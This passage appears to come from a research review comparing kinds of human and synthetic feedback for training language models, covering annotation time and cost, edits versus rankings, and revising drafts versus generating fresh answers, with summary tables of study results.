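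In a preliminary trial with one robot, corrections were the weakest type of feedback. The researchers also averaged the rewards learned from two types at a time, and the average always beat either type alone when neither was corrections. The main experiment used the same number of examples for every type, so it doesn't show which type would give the best results per hour of a person's time.

### Comparing by time and money

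*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) tested comparisons made by people against synthetic ones at equal dollar cost. Matching the number of examples instead can make an expensive kind of feedback look better than it is. Synthetic comparisons worked well with budgets as small as $200 to $400. Human comparisons matched them on helpfulness only with budgets about a hundred times larger, and didn't match them on summaries at any budget tested.

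The study didn't include edits, but it is relevant to choosing between edits and human comparisons because a cheap set of synthetic comparisons might work better than both. Banerjee and colleagues also found that one widely used collection of human comparisons was much worse than another. An experiment that reuses existing comparisons, as Yu and colleagues' did, could therefore be measuring the quality of that collection as well as the effect of the type of feedback.

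In *onPanda*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) timed people as they ranked and edited answers. For each of 21 requests to describe an image, three annotators each used a different method. In the first method, the annotator ranked four answers from a model. In the second, the annotator edited a single answer until it was good enough to use for SFT. In the third, the annotator replaced the first wrong token, either with one of the model's own likely alternatives or by typing. The software then deleted everything after that token, and the model continued from there. The annotator repeated this until the answer was good enough.

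| Measure | Ranking four answers | Editing one answer | Correcting and continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time in seconds | 336 | 681 | 330 |
| Mean time in seconds | 684 | 711 | 516 |
| Requests with an answer good enough for SFT | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Training pairs per request | 6 | 0.95 | 7.43 |
| Share of comparisons won | 29% | 55% | 67% |

The median edit took twice as long as the median ranking, but the mean was only 4% longer, because a few requests with four long and difficult answers took a very long time to rank. Annotators' wages depend on the mean, and almost half the rankings produced no usable answer, so editing was better value for collecting text to imitate. Ranking was much cheaper for collecting training pairs, although the six pairs from one ranking overlap heavily and carry less than six times as much information as one pair.

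For the last row, GPT-5.5 compared the final texts from the three methods. When people compared the corrected and continued answers with the edited ones, they preferred the corrected and continued answers only 54.8% of the time. The study was small, and each method used different software, so some of the differences could come from the interface. The study also compared the texts people produced, not models trained on them.

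Zhang and colleagues ignored the words after an error, whereas here the model rewrites them. The resulting text is also closer to the model's own style. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, was 36% higher for edited answers than for the model's normal ones, but less than 1% higher for answers that the annotator corrected and the model then continued.

### Repairing a draft or starting again

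A developer with access to a stronger model could discard a bad draft and have that model write a new answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested this using real conversations in which a user was dissatisfied, for example because one axis of a graph had no label. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new answer to each original request. It also wrote a second version, a kind of edit, after seeing the draft and the user's complaint. The researchers then used SFT to train two small models on 20,000 answers of one kind or the other from each of two collections of conversations.

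On MT-Bench, a set of short questions, the answers based on complaints gave better results than fresh ones in three of the four tests and practically the same result in the other. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, they gave worse results in all four. The largest gap was 31.8 with answers based on complaints versus 51.7 with fresh ones.

One possible explanation is that users often complain about something they hadn't asked for. A model trained to anticipate such wishes may pay less attention to the request itself, which is a disadvantage when the request is already clear. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to prevent this by sorting complaints into changes that any good answer would need, optional refinements, and anything else. The model learns the necessary changes as its normal behaviour, and a separate component learns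 when a refinement is appropriate. They also avoid training on complete rewrites, because a model asked to correct one fact may change the style and organisation as well.

Training a model on fresh answers from a stronger one can also do harm. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their image model on 1,200 descriptions by GPT-4V, the share of its answers with hallucinations rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. GPT-4V's descriptions were full of details, and the smaller model learned to include more details than it could see accurately. A corrected draft avoids this problem because it mostly describes things the model had already noticed.

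### The results side by side

The table below also includes the simulation by Tucker and colleagues, in which slightly better answers stood in for edits. None of these experiments involved training the same model separately on edits and on comparisons that people had made of the same drafts in the same amount of time.

| Experiment | Who edited or marked | Alternative | Equal effort? | Which won |
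|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* | People marked passages, a model edited them | Choices between two answers | Nearly, 9% more time for marking | Edits |
| Yu and colleagues | People corrected hallucinations | Comparisons from another project | No | Corrections |
| Wu and colleagues | People marked errors | Comparisons of four answers by the same group | Yes, about six minutes each | Markings on completeness and accuracy, no clear winner overall |
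| Zhang and colleagues | Professional translators marked errors | Pairs based on the same markings | Yes, the same annotations | Markings in German, mixed in Chinese |
| *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* | A program replaced stretches of movement | Simulated comparisons | Equal numbers, no human time | Depended on the task |
| Tucker and colleagues | A model wrote slightly better answers | Simulated choices between two answers | No human time | Slightly better answers |
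| Yang and colleagues | People edited answers | Rankings of four answers | Editing took 4% longer on average | Edits for text quality, rankings for number of pairs |
| Liu and colleagues | A model revised drafts using complaints | Fresh answers from the same model | The same number of answers | Revisions on short questions, fresh answers on complex ones |
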